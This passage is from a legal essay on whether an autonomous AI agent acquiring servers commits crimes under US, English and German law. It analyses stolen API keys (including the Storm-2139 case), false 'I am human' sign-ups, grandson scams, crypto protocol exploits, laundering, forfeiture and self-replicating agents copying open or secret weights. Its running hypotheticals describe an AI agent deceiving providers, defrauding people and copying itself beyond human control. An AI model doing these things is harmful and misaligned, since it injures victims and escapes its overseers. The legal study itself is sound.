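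| Offence | Conduct | Does it cover an invented person? | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1029(a)(2), access device fraud | Using a stolen or fraudulently obtained card number, password or key to get $1,000 or more in a year | Yes, if the user got the card or key by fraud | 10 years |
| Section 1028(a)(1), false documents | Producing a false identification document | Yes | 15 years for a driving licence |
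| Section 1028(a)(7), identity fraud | Using a real person's identifying details to commit, or in connection with, another crime | No | 5 years, or 15 if the offender gains $1,000 or more in a year |
| Section 1028A, aggravated identity theft | Using a real person's identifying details during a listed felony | No | 2 years, mandatory and added to any other sentence |

In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the two extra years under section 1028A apply only if the offender knew that the details belonged to a real person. An agent that made up a name and Social Security number might pick a real person's number by chance, but a human who did this would not be guilty of aggravated identity theft. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Court added that the misuse of the identity must be at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal. Ho's use of Merrill's name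 looks like a clear example, because it was how he got the computing power.

The federal offences that protect real people's details also depend on some other crime. If an agent used a stranger's name but paid every bill itself, and this was not fraud, the federal identity charges would probably fail too. Some state laws are stricter. Section 530.5 of California's Penal Code, for example, covers a person who uses someone else's identifying details to obtain goods or services without their consent, whether or not the seller loses money.

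### Stolen keys to AI services

Some agents don't need their own GPU because they consist of a small program and an API key. The program sends requests to a model on a company's servers, and the key is a long password that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. According to CyberScoop, the company alleged that they had used stolen API keys to sell access to accounts on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models. The buyers generated thousands of images that broke the two companies' rules, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. It later amended its complaint to name developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and alleged that they had combined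 the keys with technical methods of bypassing its controls, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The Record reports that Microsoft also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names. Microsoft alleged that one defendant appeared to have stolen keys for Google's services as well.

This was a civil suit, and the allegations are Microsoft's. But it shows that a market in stolen access to AI models already exists, and an AI agent could buy there as easily as a human. An API key is a code that gives access to an account, so the offence in section 1029 should cover the buyer once the use passes $1,000, and the offence in section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA should apply from the first answer the model returns. Under English law, knowingly using someone else's key without permission falls within section 1 of the Computer Misuse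 Act.

### Lying to a machine in English law

When an agent fills in a cloud provider's sign-up form, there may be no human submitting or reviewing it. Under England's old deception offences, prosecutors generally had to show that a human being had believed the lie, so lying to a machine was generally not enough. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Fraud Act 2006* guidance explains that the Act replaced those offences in January 2007, including obtaining property by deception under the Theft Act 1968.

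Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause somebody a loss or a risk of loss. The person must know that the statement is, or might be, untrue or misleading, but nobody has to believe it or lose anything. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to equipment or software that handles communications, even if no human sees it. Typing somebody else's PIN into a card terminal therefore counts as a representation, as does sending a false name to a website that approves customers automatically.

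The Law Commission, which reviews English law and proposes reforms, had thought such a provision unnecessary, although it accepted that the law was unclear on whether anyone could make a representation to a machine. Parliament included it anyway. The provision addresses only false statements made to machines. A person must still make the statement, so a prosecutor cannot use section 2(5) to attribute an agent's false statement to its operator. American law has no equivalent provision and needs one less, because prosecutors in a wire fraud case don't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie.

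Section 11 applies more directly to unpaid cloud bills. A person commits this offence by dishonestly obtaining services that are available only for payment, without paying in full, while knowing that payment is or might be required and intending not to pay. No false statement is necessary. Parks's conduct would fit, and so would that of an agent that found a billing error and, without reporting it, ran on a provider's machines for a month. The maximum sentence is five years, compared with ten for fraud under section 2. The person must obtain the services, so if a provider rejected the application, prosecutors would have to use section 2 or charge an attempt.

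### A false name on an account that pays

Suppose the agent earns its money honestly. It opens an account as Daniel Marsh, who does not exist, states that it is human, and pays $528 in advance every morning for 30 days. The provider receives $15,840 and loses nothing. Whether this could be wire fraud depends largely on two recent Supreme Court decisions, one of which supports liability while the other weighs against it.

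Louis Ciminelli's construction company won a $750 million development project in Buffalo after he and two others had written the selection criteria to favor it. The government argued that they had deprived the non-profit body running the project of economic information it needed to decide how to use its assets. A jury convicted Ciminelli of wire fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 28 months in prison. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The justices held that the wire fraud statute protects only traditional property, and that the right to information useful for making a decision isn't property. Justice Thomas wrote that the government's theory would make federal crimes of an almost limitless variety of deceptions traditionally handled under state contract and tort law.

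Daniel Marsh's cloud provider would very likely say that it had a right to know it was dealing with software. After *Ciminelli*, depriving the provider of that knowledge can't by itself support a conviction.

Stamatios Kousisis managed painting projects on two Philadelphia landmarks for Pennsylvania's transport department. The contracts required some of the work to go to a disadvantaged business, and he promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from one, but that business only passed invoices along for a small fee. The painting was satisfactory, and Kousisis's company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. He argued that the department had received full value for its money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), all nine justices upheld the fraud convictions. Justice Barrett, writing for seven of them, held that a person who uses a material lie to get someone to hand over money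 or property commits wire fraud even if he gives equal value in return. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) that the victims' injury in such a case is that they spent money in reliance on lies.

A prosecutor would therefore accuse the agent of using a false name to get computing time, without mentioning the provider's right to information. Payment in full would not in itself be a defence. The prosecutor would still have to show that computing time is property and that the lie was material.

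Computing time is probably property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), a case about politically motivated lane closures at a bridge, the Supreme Court accepted that a government's right to its employees' time and labour can support a property fraud charge. A month's use of a company's GPUs seems at least as close to traditional property, since the machines are physical and nobody else can use them during that time. Neither Parks's case nor Ho's tested the point, because Parks pleaded guilty and Ho was convicted under Singapore law. A prosecutor would need to draft the charge carefully, alleging that the provider lost the use of eight GPUs rather than the power to choose its customers, because the latter sounds a lot like the argument that failed in *Ciminelli*.

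A further difficulty is that Kousisis was a seller who delivered something other than what he had promised, while Daniel Marsh is a buyer and the provider receives exactly the dollars it asked for. Two justices were worried about cases of this kind. Justice Gorsuch imagined a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction, does excellent work and collects her pay. He thought there is no fraud if the victim gets everything the defendant promised, and he called a Barrett footnote suggesting otherwise "unsound dicta" (dicta are remarks that don't bind later courts). Barrett replied that the footnote was essential to the decision. Justice Sotomayor's example is closer to the agent's case. A property developer beats other bidders for a house by saying he wants to raise a family there, and then pays his full bid. She would have left the question of whether this is fraud for a future case.

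If lower courts follow the majority's wording, the agent that pays can be committing wire fraud. They may well look for a way to avoid that result, most obviously by finding that the deception was not material.

### When "I am human" is a material lie

The Court did not settle what makes a lie material. Kousisis's lawyers proposed the traditional test, under which a statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knows or should know that the listener does. The government proposed a stricter test, under which the lie must go to the essence of the bargain. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes the law on materiality as "deeply unsettled".

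Thomas and Sotomayor disagreed about how the stricter test would apply to Kousisis himself, and their reasons carry over to cloud accounts fairly well. Thomas pointed out that the contracts were for repairing bridges, and that the requirement to use a disadvantaged business did not affect the quality of the repairs. He also noted that if a customer knows others are breaking a term and keeps paying them anyway, that is strong evidence the term is immaterial. Sotomayor replied that the contracts expressly called the requirement material, that the department had devoted a whole phase of the bidding to checking it, and that it risked legal sanctions if it ignored the rule.

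An AI system might tick an "I am human" box that a computing provider put on its sign-up page to keep out spam. The provider takes payment in advance and never checks who its customers are, and they run automated programs on its machines all day. The lie has little to do with the bargain, which is computing time for money, so even under the traditional test a jury might decide that it didn't matter to the provider.

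The lie matters more if the provider gives each new customer $300 of free credit. Someone who opens fifty accounts under fifty invented human identities gets $15,000 of free computing, almost as much as the example agent's monthly bill, and this is ordinary fraud whichever test applies. A false name can also matter on an account with monthly billing, even if the customer eventually pays, because the provider's decision to extend credit was based partly on who the customer was.

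The most difficult prepaid case involves a provider that refuses to serve AI agents acting without a human, asks for identity documents, and closes accounts when it discovers a breach. The agent knows that the provider would refuse it the server if it told the truth, so the lie is probably material under the traditional test. Under the stricter test, a defence lawyer could still argue that the essence of the deal was money for computing. Sotomayor's reasoning suggests that this argument would be much weaker if a statute required providers to verify that a human stood behind each account, because the lie would then expose the provider to penalties. Such a requirement could turn a doubtful fraud into a fairly clear one without any change to the fraud statutes.

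Whether a statement is false also depends on whom it is about. If an operator tells her agent to open an account in her own name, the agent can truthfully tick a box confirming that the customer is human. The confirmation would be false only if it were about whoever is filling in the form, or if the human customer didn't exist.

### Breaches of contract that are not fraud

Many providers' terms require accurate registration details and forbid certain uses. An agent that registered truthfully but later used the service in a forbidden way would normally have committed only a breach of contract, because it did not lie to get the computing power. The provider could close the account and sue for any loss.

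An agent that accepted the terms while already planning to break them is at greater legal risk. The wire fraud statute covers false promises as well as false statements of fact, and clicking "I agree" is a promise. If every such click were fraud, federal prosecutors could charge anyone who accepted terms of service without intending to obey some minor clause. That would revive, under a different statute, the concern about private rules becoming criminal law that shaped *Van Buren*. The main safeguard is the requirement that the false promise be material. Justice Thomas recalled an earlier decision in which the Court refused to treat a government contractor's use of foreign staplers as automatically material, even if the contract required American ones.

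A provider that lost no money could shut down Daniel Marsh's account but would struggle to win damages from whoever was behind it. According to Barrett's opinion, courts traditionally let the victim of a material deception cancel the contract without showing financial loss, but a claim for damages for deceit requires such a loss.

### The paying customer in England

English prosecutors would have more trouble with the prepaid account. Section 11 of the Fraud Act cannot apply, because the agent pays in full. Section 2 requires an intention to gain or to cause loss, and section 5 limits both to money or other property. Because the agent pays in advance, the provider neither loses anything nor risks a loss. The agent gains a service, which English law does not generally treat as property. This helps explain why section 11 exists as a separate offence. A prosecutor could argue that the agent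 lied in order to make money with the server later, but the lie would then lead to the gain only indirectly. A jury would also have to find the conduct dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, and it might not, because many people have given a website a false name.

The prosecutor might argue under the Computer Misuse Act that the provider had allowed only Daniel Marsh to use the server and that, because he does not exist, nobody had permission. It is hard to predict how a court would rule on that argument, because a provider that knowingly accepts money from whoever holds the password has arguably consented to that person using the server.

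This is the reverse of the position on misused machines, where English law went further than the CFAA. But the defendant's advantage lasts only as long as the provider accepts a typed name. If the provider asks for a passport or driving licence and the agent sends a forgery, the Identity Documents Act 2010 becomes relevant. Under the Act, it is an offence to possess a false identity document intending to use it to establish personal information about oneself, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone lost money, so Daniel Marsh's payments in advance every morning would not help the defendant.

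## Scams for money and the spending of the proceeds

Daniel Marsh's provider would accept stolen money just as readily. Scamming thirty-two people out of $500 each would bring in $16,000, just over the month's bill. The fraud on those people is complete before the agent rents anything, and paying the provider with their money may be a second offence.

### Scams, threats and stolen coins

The agent might write to a pensioner pretending to be her grandson, say that the police have arrested him, and ask for $500 to pay a lawyer. A human who sent that message would be guilty of wire fraud in the United States and of fraud under section 2 of the Fraud Act in England. Both offences apply whatever tool the sender used, including a script or a clone of the grandson's voice. The doubts about a customer who pays in full don't arise here, because the pensioner gets nothing for her money.

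Extortion doesn't require a lie. The usual online example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Section 1030(a)(7) of the CFAA covers a person who, to extort money, threatens to damage a protected computer or publish data taken from it, or demands payment to undo damage already done. The Hobbs Act, the main federal extortion statute, carries up to 20 years in prison for obtaining property through the wrongful use of fear, including fear of financial harm. In England the offence is blackmail, which carries up to 14 years and is complete once the offender makes the demand, even if the victim ignores it.

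Cryptocurrency is easy to steal because anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the coins in it. If an agent got into a stranger's laptop, found a key and emptied the wallet, the break-in would be hacking and taking the coins would be theft. The Theft Act's definition of property includes intangible things, and Parliament confirmed in the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 that digital assets can be property even if they fit neither traditional category. US federal law has no general offence of stealing private property, so federal prosecutors tend to charge hacking, wire fraud or money laundering, or leave the theft to the states.

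All this is plainly criminal, but few offenders face a court. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, mostly from fraud. The official crime survey for England and Wales estimated 4.5 million frauds, online and offline, in the year to March 2022. The National Audit Office counted 4,816 fraud offences that led to a charge or summons that year. That is about one for every 930 frauds, and convictions must be rarer. The agent's thirty-two victims might all live in different towns, and a police force is unlikely to spend much of a detective's time on a loss of $500.

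### Taking money from software

The pensioner loses her money because she believes a false story, but some cryptocurrency is lent and exchanged without a person deciding each transaction. Programs called protocols do this automatically on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Many protocols don't ask users who they are, which would suit an AI agent. In two recent American cases, men took large sums by exploiting such software, and judges held that they had not committed wire fraud.

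Avraham Eisenberg obtained about $110 million from a protocol called Mango Markets in October 2022. He traded with himself to push up the price of its token, MNGO, and then borrowed other users' cryptocurrency against his inflated holdings. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that he called this a successful and legal trading strategy. In 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

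In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud and vacated his other two convictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). He vacated those two because the trial was held in the wrong district, so prosecutors could in principle bring the charges again elsewhere. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. Prosecutors said that by pressing the "borrow" button, Eisenberg had implied that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable. But Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that borrowers there had to repay. The button could just as well have read "access collateral". The software had also calculated the collateral's value itself, using the real prices at that moment.

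Prosecutors have appealed against the acquittal, and the appeal appears to be pending. In a brief filed in December 2025, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts in credit until they had repaid. They also compared the protocol to the programs that banks use to approve loans, according to DL News. The user guide argument seems stronger than the bank comparison, because Mango's program didn't ask Eisenberg for anything like the income figure that a bank's program requests. An applicant who inflates that figure has lied to the bank, and Subramanian's reasoning wouldn't excuse him.

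His victory was also narrower than his supporters' popular slogan, "code is law", suggests. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not treat Mango's design as relevant to the alleged manipulation of MNGO's price on other trading platforms. An agent that rigged a price on an ordinary exchange to trick a protocol could still be committing market manipulation.

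The second case concerned two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, and about $25 million that they took from three traders in April 2023. The traders ran bots on Ethereum, a large blockchain. Bots of this kind look for someone else's pending purchase, buy the same coin just ahead of it, and sell as soon as the purchase has raised the price. The brothers used this habit against them, in a scheme that took months to plan and about 12 seconds to carry out:

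- They set up more than a dozen validators, the computers that take turns adding a block of transactions to the ledger.
- When one of their validators got its turn, they sent out eight bait transactions, which looked like purchases of thinly traded coins. The bots spent about $25 million on those coins, expecting to sell them at a profit.
- Validators normally have to commit to a block before they can see what is in it. The brothers' validator signed a summary of the block with two important fields set to zero. The relay, a program that passes blocks to validators, did not check those fields and released the contents.
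- The brothers then replaced their purchases with sales, so that the bots' money went to them and the bots were left with coins that hardly anyone wanted.

Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury could not agree after three days of deliberation and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial. The brothers then asked her to acquit them. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that prosecutors at the hearing distinguished the case from Eisenberg's. According to its specifications, the software was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks, and its makers had fixed the bug within 24 hours. The bots' owners had testified that they would never have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen. The judge asked whether the penalty that Ethereum automatically imposes for an invalid signature, which the brothers had paid, worked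 like a rule. Their lawyer answered that it was only a disincentive.

Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, she found that the false fields could not be material because they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She described Ethereum as an adversarial environment without terms of use. The laundering charge also failed, because without a fraud there were no proceeds to launder. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked.

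Clarke's decision to acquit the brothers is probably final. Their jury never reached a verdict, so reversing her decision would mean a second trial after an acquittal, which the constitutional rule against double jeopardy forbids. Subramanian's decision in Eisenberg's case is not final, because an appeal court that disagrees with it can restore the jury's guilty verdict.

When a lie to a person fails, there is usually room to argue that it could have worked. That argument may not be available when the lie is told to software with a bug like this one, because a program that never reads a field can't be influenced by what is in it. The wire fraud statute may therefore give badly written software less protection than careful software. Whoever stood behind Daniel Marsh could likewise argue that a false name couldn't have influenced a sign-up page that accepts any name, although the name might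 still have mattered to the provider's staff.

Neither ruling binds other judges. But if they are right, an agent could raise its $15,840 by exploiting a flaw in a protocol that anyone can use without answering any questions, and this would not be wire fraud. A hacking charge would be difficult too, because after *Van Buren* it is hard to say that a user broke into a system that is open to everyone.

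### Offences that need no deceived human

Ordinary fraud under section 263 of the German Criminal Code requires that a person be mistaken, and a cash machine can't be mistaken. German lawmakers therefore added section 263a, computer fraud, in 1986. It covers a person who seeks an unlawful financial gain and damages someone else's assets by influencing the result of a data processing operation. The offender can do this by configuring a program incorrectly, using false or incomplete data, using data without authority, or any other unauthorised influence. The maximum sentence is normally five years, as for ordinary fraud.

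In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, ruled on the fourth method in the case of a gambler who had unlawfully obtained a slot machine's program and used it to work out when to press the button. The court held that this was computer fraud, even though he had used real coins and entered no false information.

Article 8 of the Budapest Convention requires members to have a similar offence. A person commits it by intentionally and without right causing someone else to lose property, either by entering, altering, deleting or suppressing computer data or by interfering with a computer system. The person must also intend, fraudulently or dishonestly, to gain an economic benefit without right. The brothers' swap of purchases for sales looks like an alteration of data that caused three traders to lose property, whether or not any program read the zeros.

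Defendants like them would still have an argument, because both texts require the offender to have acted without right or without authority, even though neither requires that a human be deceived. The slot-machine player had obtained his knowledge unlawfully, whereas anyone may read the code of most blockchain protocols. German courts also tend to interpret the third method, using data without authority, by asking whether the same conduct would have deceived a human clerk, which partly brings back the question of deception. If a protocol has no terms of use and executes whatever its code permits, a German defence lawyer would argue that the user had a right to act as he did. The dispute would then be about whether there was a rule against the conduct, rather than whether there was a lie, as in the American cases.

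The United States joined the convention in 2006 without creating a new offence for article 8, relying on the wire fraud statute and the CFAA. The recent acquittals suggest that these statutes leave a larger gap than Congress supposed. English law may leave a smaller one, because theft, unlike fraud under section 2, does not require a false representation. The House of Lords has held that a person can appropriate property even if its owner consents to the transfer, so a case like Eisenberg's might depend mainly on whether ordinary people would call the conduct dishonest.

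### Paying the server bill with victims' money

If the agent pays for the server with the $16,000 it collected through the grandson scam, two federal money laundering offences might apply to the payment. Both require that the money be the proceeds of a crime on a long statutory list, which includes wire fraud and most CFAA offences, and that the person making the payment know the money came from crime.

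Section 1956 has no minimum amount, but it requires a further purpose or further knowledge, such as intending the payment to promote more of the listed crime, or knowing that it is designed to hide where the money came from or who controls it. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Section 1957 does not require that further purpose or knowledge. It covers anyone who knowingly makes a transaction of more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds through a bank or other financial institution, even if they spend the money openly and do not know which crime produced it. The maximum sentence is 10 years.

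How the agent pays therefore matters a lot. The table is based on a human who knew about the scams and paid from the same account, through a bank and in his own name.

| Payment | Section 1956 | Section 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of $15,840 for a server that runs more scams | Yes, because it promotes them | Yes |
| Thirty daily payments of $528 for the same server | Yes | No, because each is under $10,000 |
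| One payment of $15,840 for a server that does only honest work | Probably not | Yes |
| Thirty daily payments of $528 for honest work | Probably not | No |

A jury could infer an aim of concealment from paying as Daniel Marsh, or from first passing the coins through a string of wallets, so section 1956 could cover the honest-work payments as well. Section 1957 might not cover a payment straight from the agent's wallet to the provider's, since no financial institution handles it. Courts disagree about how prosecutors must show which money paid the bill when a wallet holds both honest earnings and scam money.

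The scams would still be crimes in every row. But an agent that raised money by fraud and then switched to honest work could keep running on that money, and if it paid in small enough amounts, American law might not treat the spending as an offence. English law is stricter. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence to transfer, convert or use criminal property of almost any value if the person knows or suspects that it is criminal property, so all four payments would be offences.

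### The hosting company

The provider in this example receives $15,840 that in fairness belongs to thirty-two other people. If it suspects nothing, it has committed neither American offence, because both require knowledge. Unlike a bank, it has no general duty to ask where a customer's money came from.

American courts treat wilful blindness, also called conscious avoidance, as a form of knowledge, so a server provider may be treated as knowing that a customer is paying with stolen money if it deliberately avoids finding out. Wilful blindness generally means that a person believed a fact was highly probable and took care not to confirm it. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld convictions over IcomTech, a $58 million cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme. The defendants had argued that nobody had shown they knew it was a fraud. *2nd Circ. Backs $58M IcomTech Ponzi Convictions, Sentences* (Kim,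 2026) reports that the court found enough red flags to justify telling the jury about conscious avoidance. Those defendants were behind the scheme, and a company that only rents out servers is much further removed from the fraud. But if three victims wrote to the provider with the account's details, and a manager told staff to stop opening such letters, prosecutors could plausibly argue that the provider knew later payments came from fraud.

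In England, a person who deals with criminal money can be guilty of money laundering even if they only suspected its origin. The courts have held that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the money is criminal. A company that charged a fair price has a defence to the offence of acquiring or using criminal property, but not if it knew or suspected that its services might help someone commit crimes. Providing a server to a scamming agent is help of this kind. A provider that is suspicious of a payment can protect itself by reporting it to the National Crime Agency and waiting for consent before dealing with the money.

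### Taking the agent's wallet

If nobody is available to prosecute, the US government can bring a civil forfeiture case against the property itself, as in *United States v. Approximately 127,271 Bitcoin*. Under section 981 of the federal criminal code, it can take property involved in money laundering, or traceable to wire fraud, most hacking offences and many other crimes. It has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, and nobody has to be convicted.

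Those 127,271 bitcoin were worth about $15 billion when prosecutors in Brooklyn filed the case in October 2025. They alleged that the coins came from investment scams run out of compounds in Cambodia. Chen Zhi, the man they accused of running the business, was still at large, but the government already held the coins.

After a conviction, a court can order forfeiture against the person himself, for more than he has left, whereas a civil forfeiture case reaches only the particular property that the government can identify. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and an $11 billion forfeiture order against him (ABI, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, 2026).

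Forfeiting the agent's $16,000 could be quick. The government has to notify anyone who might own the property, but if nobody objects, an agency can usually complete the forfeiture of assets worth up to $500,000 without a judge. The agent can't object, because it owns nothing. Its operator could, but she would have to swear that the wallet was hers, which would connect her to thirty-two frauds. After the forfeiture, the government can return the money to the victims. English police have had similar powers since 2024 to seize cryptocurrency and ask a magistrates' court to forfeit it.

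A court order does not by itself transfer the coins, however. If the agent keeps its money at an exchange, the exchange will normally comply with a warrant, and the companies that issue the main dollar-linked coins can freeze them in any wallet. If the agent holds bitcoin in its own wallet, investigators have to find the private key. They can search the rented server for it with a warrant, and it may be stored there, but an agent with copies elsewhere could empty the wallet first.

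The speed of a freeze also matters, because the agent spends what it steals. If it pays $528 a day, it has $8,080 left after 15 days and almost nothing after 30. The provider can keep what it has already received, since the law protects a seller who gave fair value and had no reason to suspect the money was stolen. Unless the agent had other money or could steal more, a freeze on day 15 would still stop the server by the next day if the agent paid daily, or within about two weeks if it had prepaid for the rest of the month. The freeze would not delete any copies the agent had already made.

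Forfeiture requires an offence, though not a convicted offender, and that requirement may prove a more serious obstacle than the missing key. If no human intended any fraud, a claimant could argue that there was no wire fraud and so the $16,000 is not the proceeds of one. The argument might never be raised, because nobody would come forward to claim an abandoned wallet. But an operator who did not know what her agent was doing could make it with some force, and she would be asking to keep money that thirty-two people had lost.

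## Earning money and buying computing power lawfully

In the fourth version of the example, the agent writes software for satisfied customers, takes payment in cryptocurrency, and gives truthful details when it rents the eight-GPU server. Once it has saved enough, it rents a second server and starts a copy of itself there. Together, the two copies must earn at least $44 an hour, or $31,680 over 30 days. Several people have built agents meant to support themselves in roughly this way, and the agents whose accounts are public have earned very little.

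### Agents with a wallet and a bill

Conway Research's *automaton* is free code for an AI agent that its makers describe as self-replicating and needing "No human operator". The set-up program creates a wallet and asks for the address of the agent's creator. An automaton has to pay for its own computing and stops running when it can't. The project's founder has bought servers to host automatons. The project's description gives no earnings figures for any of them.

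A developer in Poland has published the results of asking an AI agent to pay for itself. In August 2026 he gave it a server and a wallet holding 21.5 USDC (a digital coin worth a dollar). A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC, so the agent had made $1.11, while the server cost him about $10 a day. The agent entered 50 bounties (tasks with a prize), had no entry rejected and twice came first, but it never found a regular customer. His funding request on Manifund, *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, includes a count of sales on x402, a system through which programs pay each other for web requests. Sales across its 15,155 listings came to about $32,000 in 30 days, and 68% of that went to one seller of gift cards. The roughly $10,000 that went to all the other sellers would not have paid for one eight-GPU server.

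In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each and expected them to cover their own costs. None earned enough to keep running, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, an agent called sami sold a stranger a book of its essays for $5, enough to rent the example server for about 14 minutes. The researchers count this as the first money an agent earned outside a task they had assigned. *79 days, 2370 spent, 50 earned*, a post on sami's blog, samiopenlife, had already listed sami's income as $50 against $2,370 of costs.

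These are only a handful of agents, and the OpenLife ones ran on models that are now well behind the best. The Polish developer warns that his agent may not be good enough. Newer models can still lose money when they make purchases. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on spending a client's money, and nine of them fell for a seller's trap at least once.

It is easier to automate copying a program than earning money. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) describe a program they wrote, with no language model in it, that rents its own server with bitcoin and shares freely licensed videos. Every twelve hours it checks its funds. If it could pay for a second server and still have about 90 days' rent left, it rents one, installs a copy of itself there and gives the copy 40% of its remaining bitcoin. The researchers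 tested the program on a replica of a real hosting marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, it spread to 33 servers in 25 days, and the last server expired on day 153. With simulated income, it kept going for 510 days. The researchers had set that income at ten times the rent, so the experiment shows that the copying works but doesn't show whether anyone would pay.

### From the first customer to the second server

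Suppose the example agent does find customers. Selling them software is lawful, and neither American federal law nor English law has a general offence of letting a program do paid work. Failing to correct a customer who assumes that a human wrote his code is not by itself fraud. If he asks, and the agent claims to be human to get the job, a prosecutor would have a stronger case than against the cloud customer who paid but gave a false name. The agent, like Kousisis, would be a seller who took money under a false description. To stay within the law, the agent therefore has to admit that it is software if asked, and may lose some customers by doing so.

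An agent with an honest purpose can still take improper steps to achieve it. Masumori and colleagues report that a stranger emailed an API key to one of the OpenLife agents, which used it to run a command without first finding out who the stranger was. If the key had been stolen, using it could have been unauthorised access, though an equally naive human would probably have lacked the knowledge or intent that the offence requires.

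Holding the earnings is not an offence either. Anyone can generate a private key, and no bank has to approve the wallet. But the coins need an owner, and the agent can't be one, which causes a problem later.

The next step is to make a contract with the provider. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act also recognises contracts made by programs, as long as the law can attribute the program's action to the person being bound. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that agency law requires both the agent and the principal, for whom the agent acts, to be persons. Courts would normally treat the program as the operator's tool, like a vending machine, so the operator is the provider's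 customer even if she never saw the order.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that a trading platform breached its contract by cancelling trades made at about 250 times the market rate. One company's program had sold ether for bitcoin at that rate after a fault on the platform. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority asked what the programmer had known, because the program had no knowledge in the legal sense. An English court would probably find this reasoning persuasive, and it would bind an operator even to very unusual purchases made by its system.

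Whether the agent can rent the server without lying depends on what information the provider requires. If the form requires a customer's name, the agent can give its operator's name, if she has authorised this, or the name of a company she owns. SporeStack, the marketplace that Dogariu and Pouwelse copied for their tests, takes bitcoin and doesn't even require an email address, so an agent can rent there without lying. The provider commits no offence by selling computing time to an honest customer it knows nothing about.

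The second server involves the same acts, plus the copying. So far, a human who did everything the agent has done would not be guilty of any offence, and neither the operator nor the provider has committed one.

### Copying open and secret models

To start the second copy, the agent sends a file of weights to the new server. If the model is open-weight, its developer has usually published it under a licence. The common Apache 2.0 licence lets anybody copy, modify and sell the model if they pass on the licence and its accompanying notices. Some developers use stricter licences that forbid commercial use or a list of harmful uses. An agent that earned money with a model licensed only for research would breach that model's licence.

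Civil courts normally handle that breach. American law makes it a crime to infringe copyright wilfully for commercial advantage or private financial gain, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, because American copyright requires a human author and training software sets the weights.

The Apache licence is also addressed to an individual or a legal entity. The operator is the licensee while she is using the agent. If no person is using the agent any more, one could argue that nobody holds the licence under which the copy was made, but in that case there is also no one who has infringed it.

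Copying a company's secret model may be trade secret theft, even if the agent pays for the new server with lawfully earned money. Under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, a person commits this crime by knowingly taking or copying a trade secret without authorisation. Prosecutors must also prove that the person intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a leading company's best model would very likely qualify.

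In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of trade secret theft and economic espionage. He faces up to ten years in prison for each count of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyer had argued that the documents he copied were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal laws. The same concern about private rules had helped Van Buren, but it didn't help Ding because section 1832 depends on what the person took and why, not on whether he was allowed into the system.

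Section 1832 would fit well if an employee told an agent to copy its own secret weights to his private server so that he could sell access. It fits badly if the agent copied them unprompted, because no human would have had the intent and it would be hard to name anyone who was meant to benefit. The statute refers to the benefit of "anyone other than the owner", and a second copy of the model is not a person. The copying might therefore not be trade secret theft, even though the company would have lost its most valuable secret.

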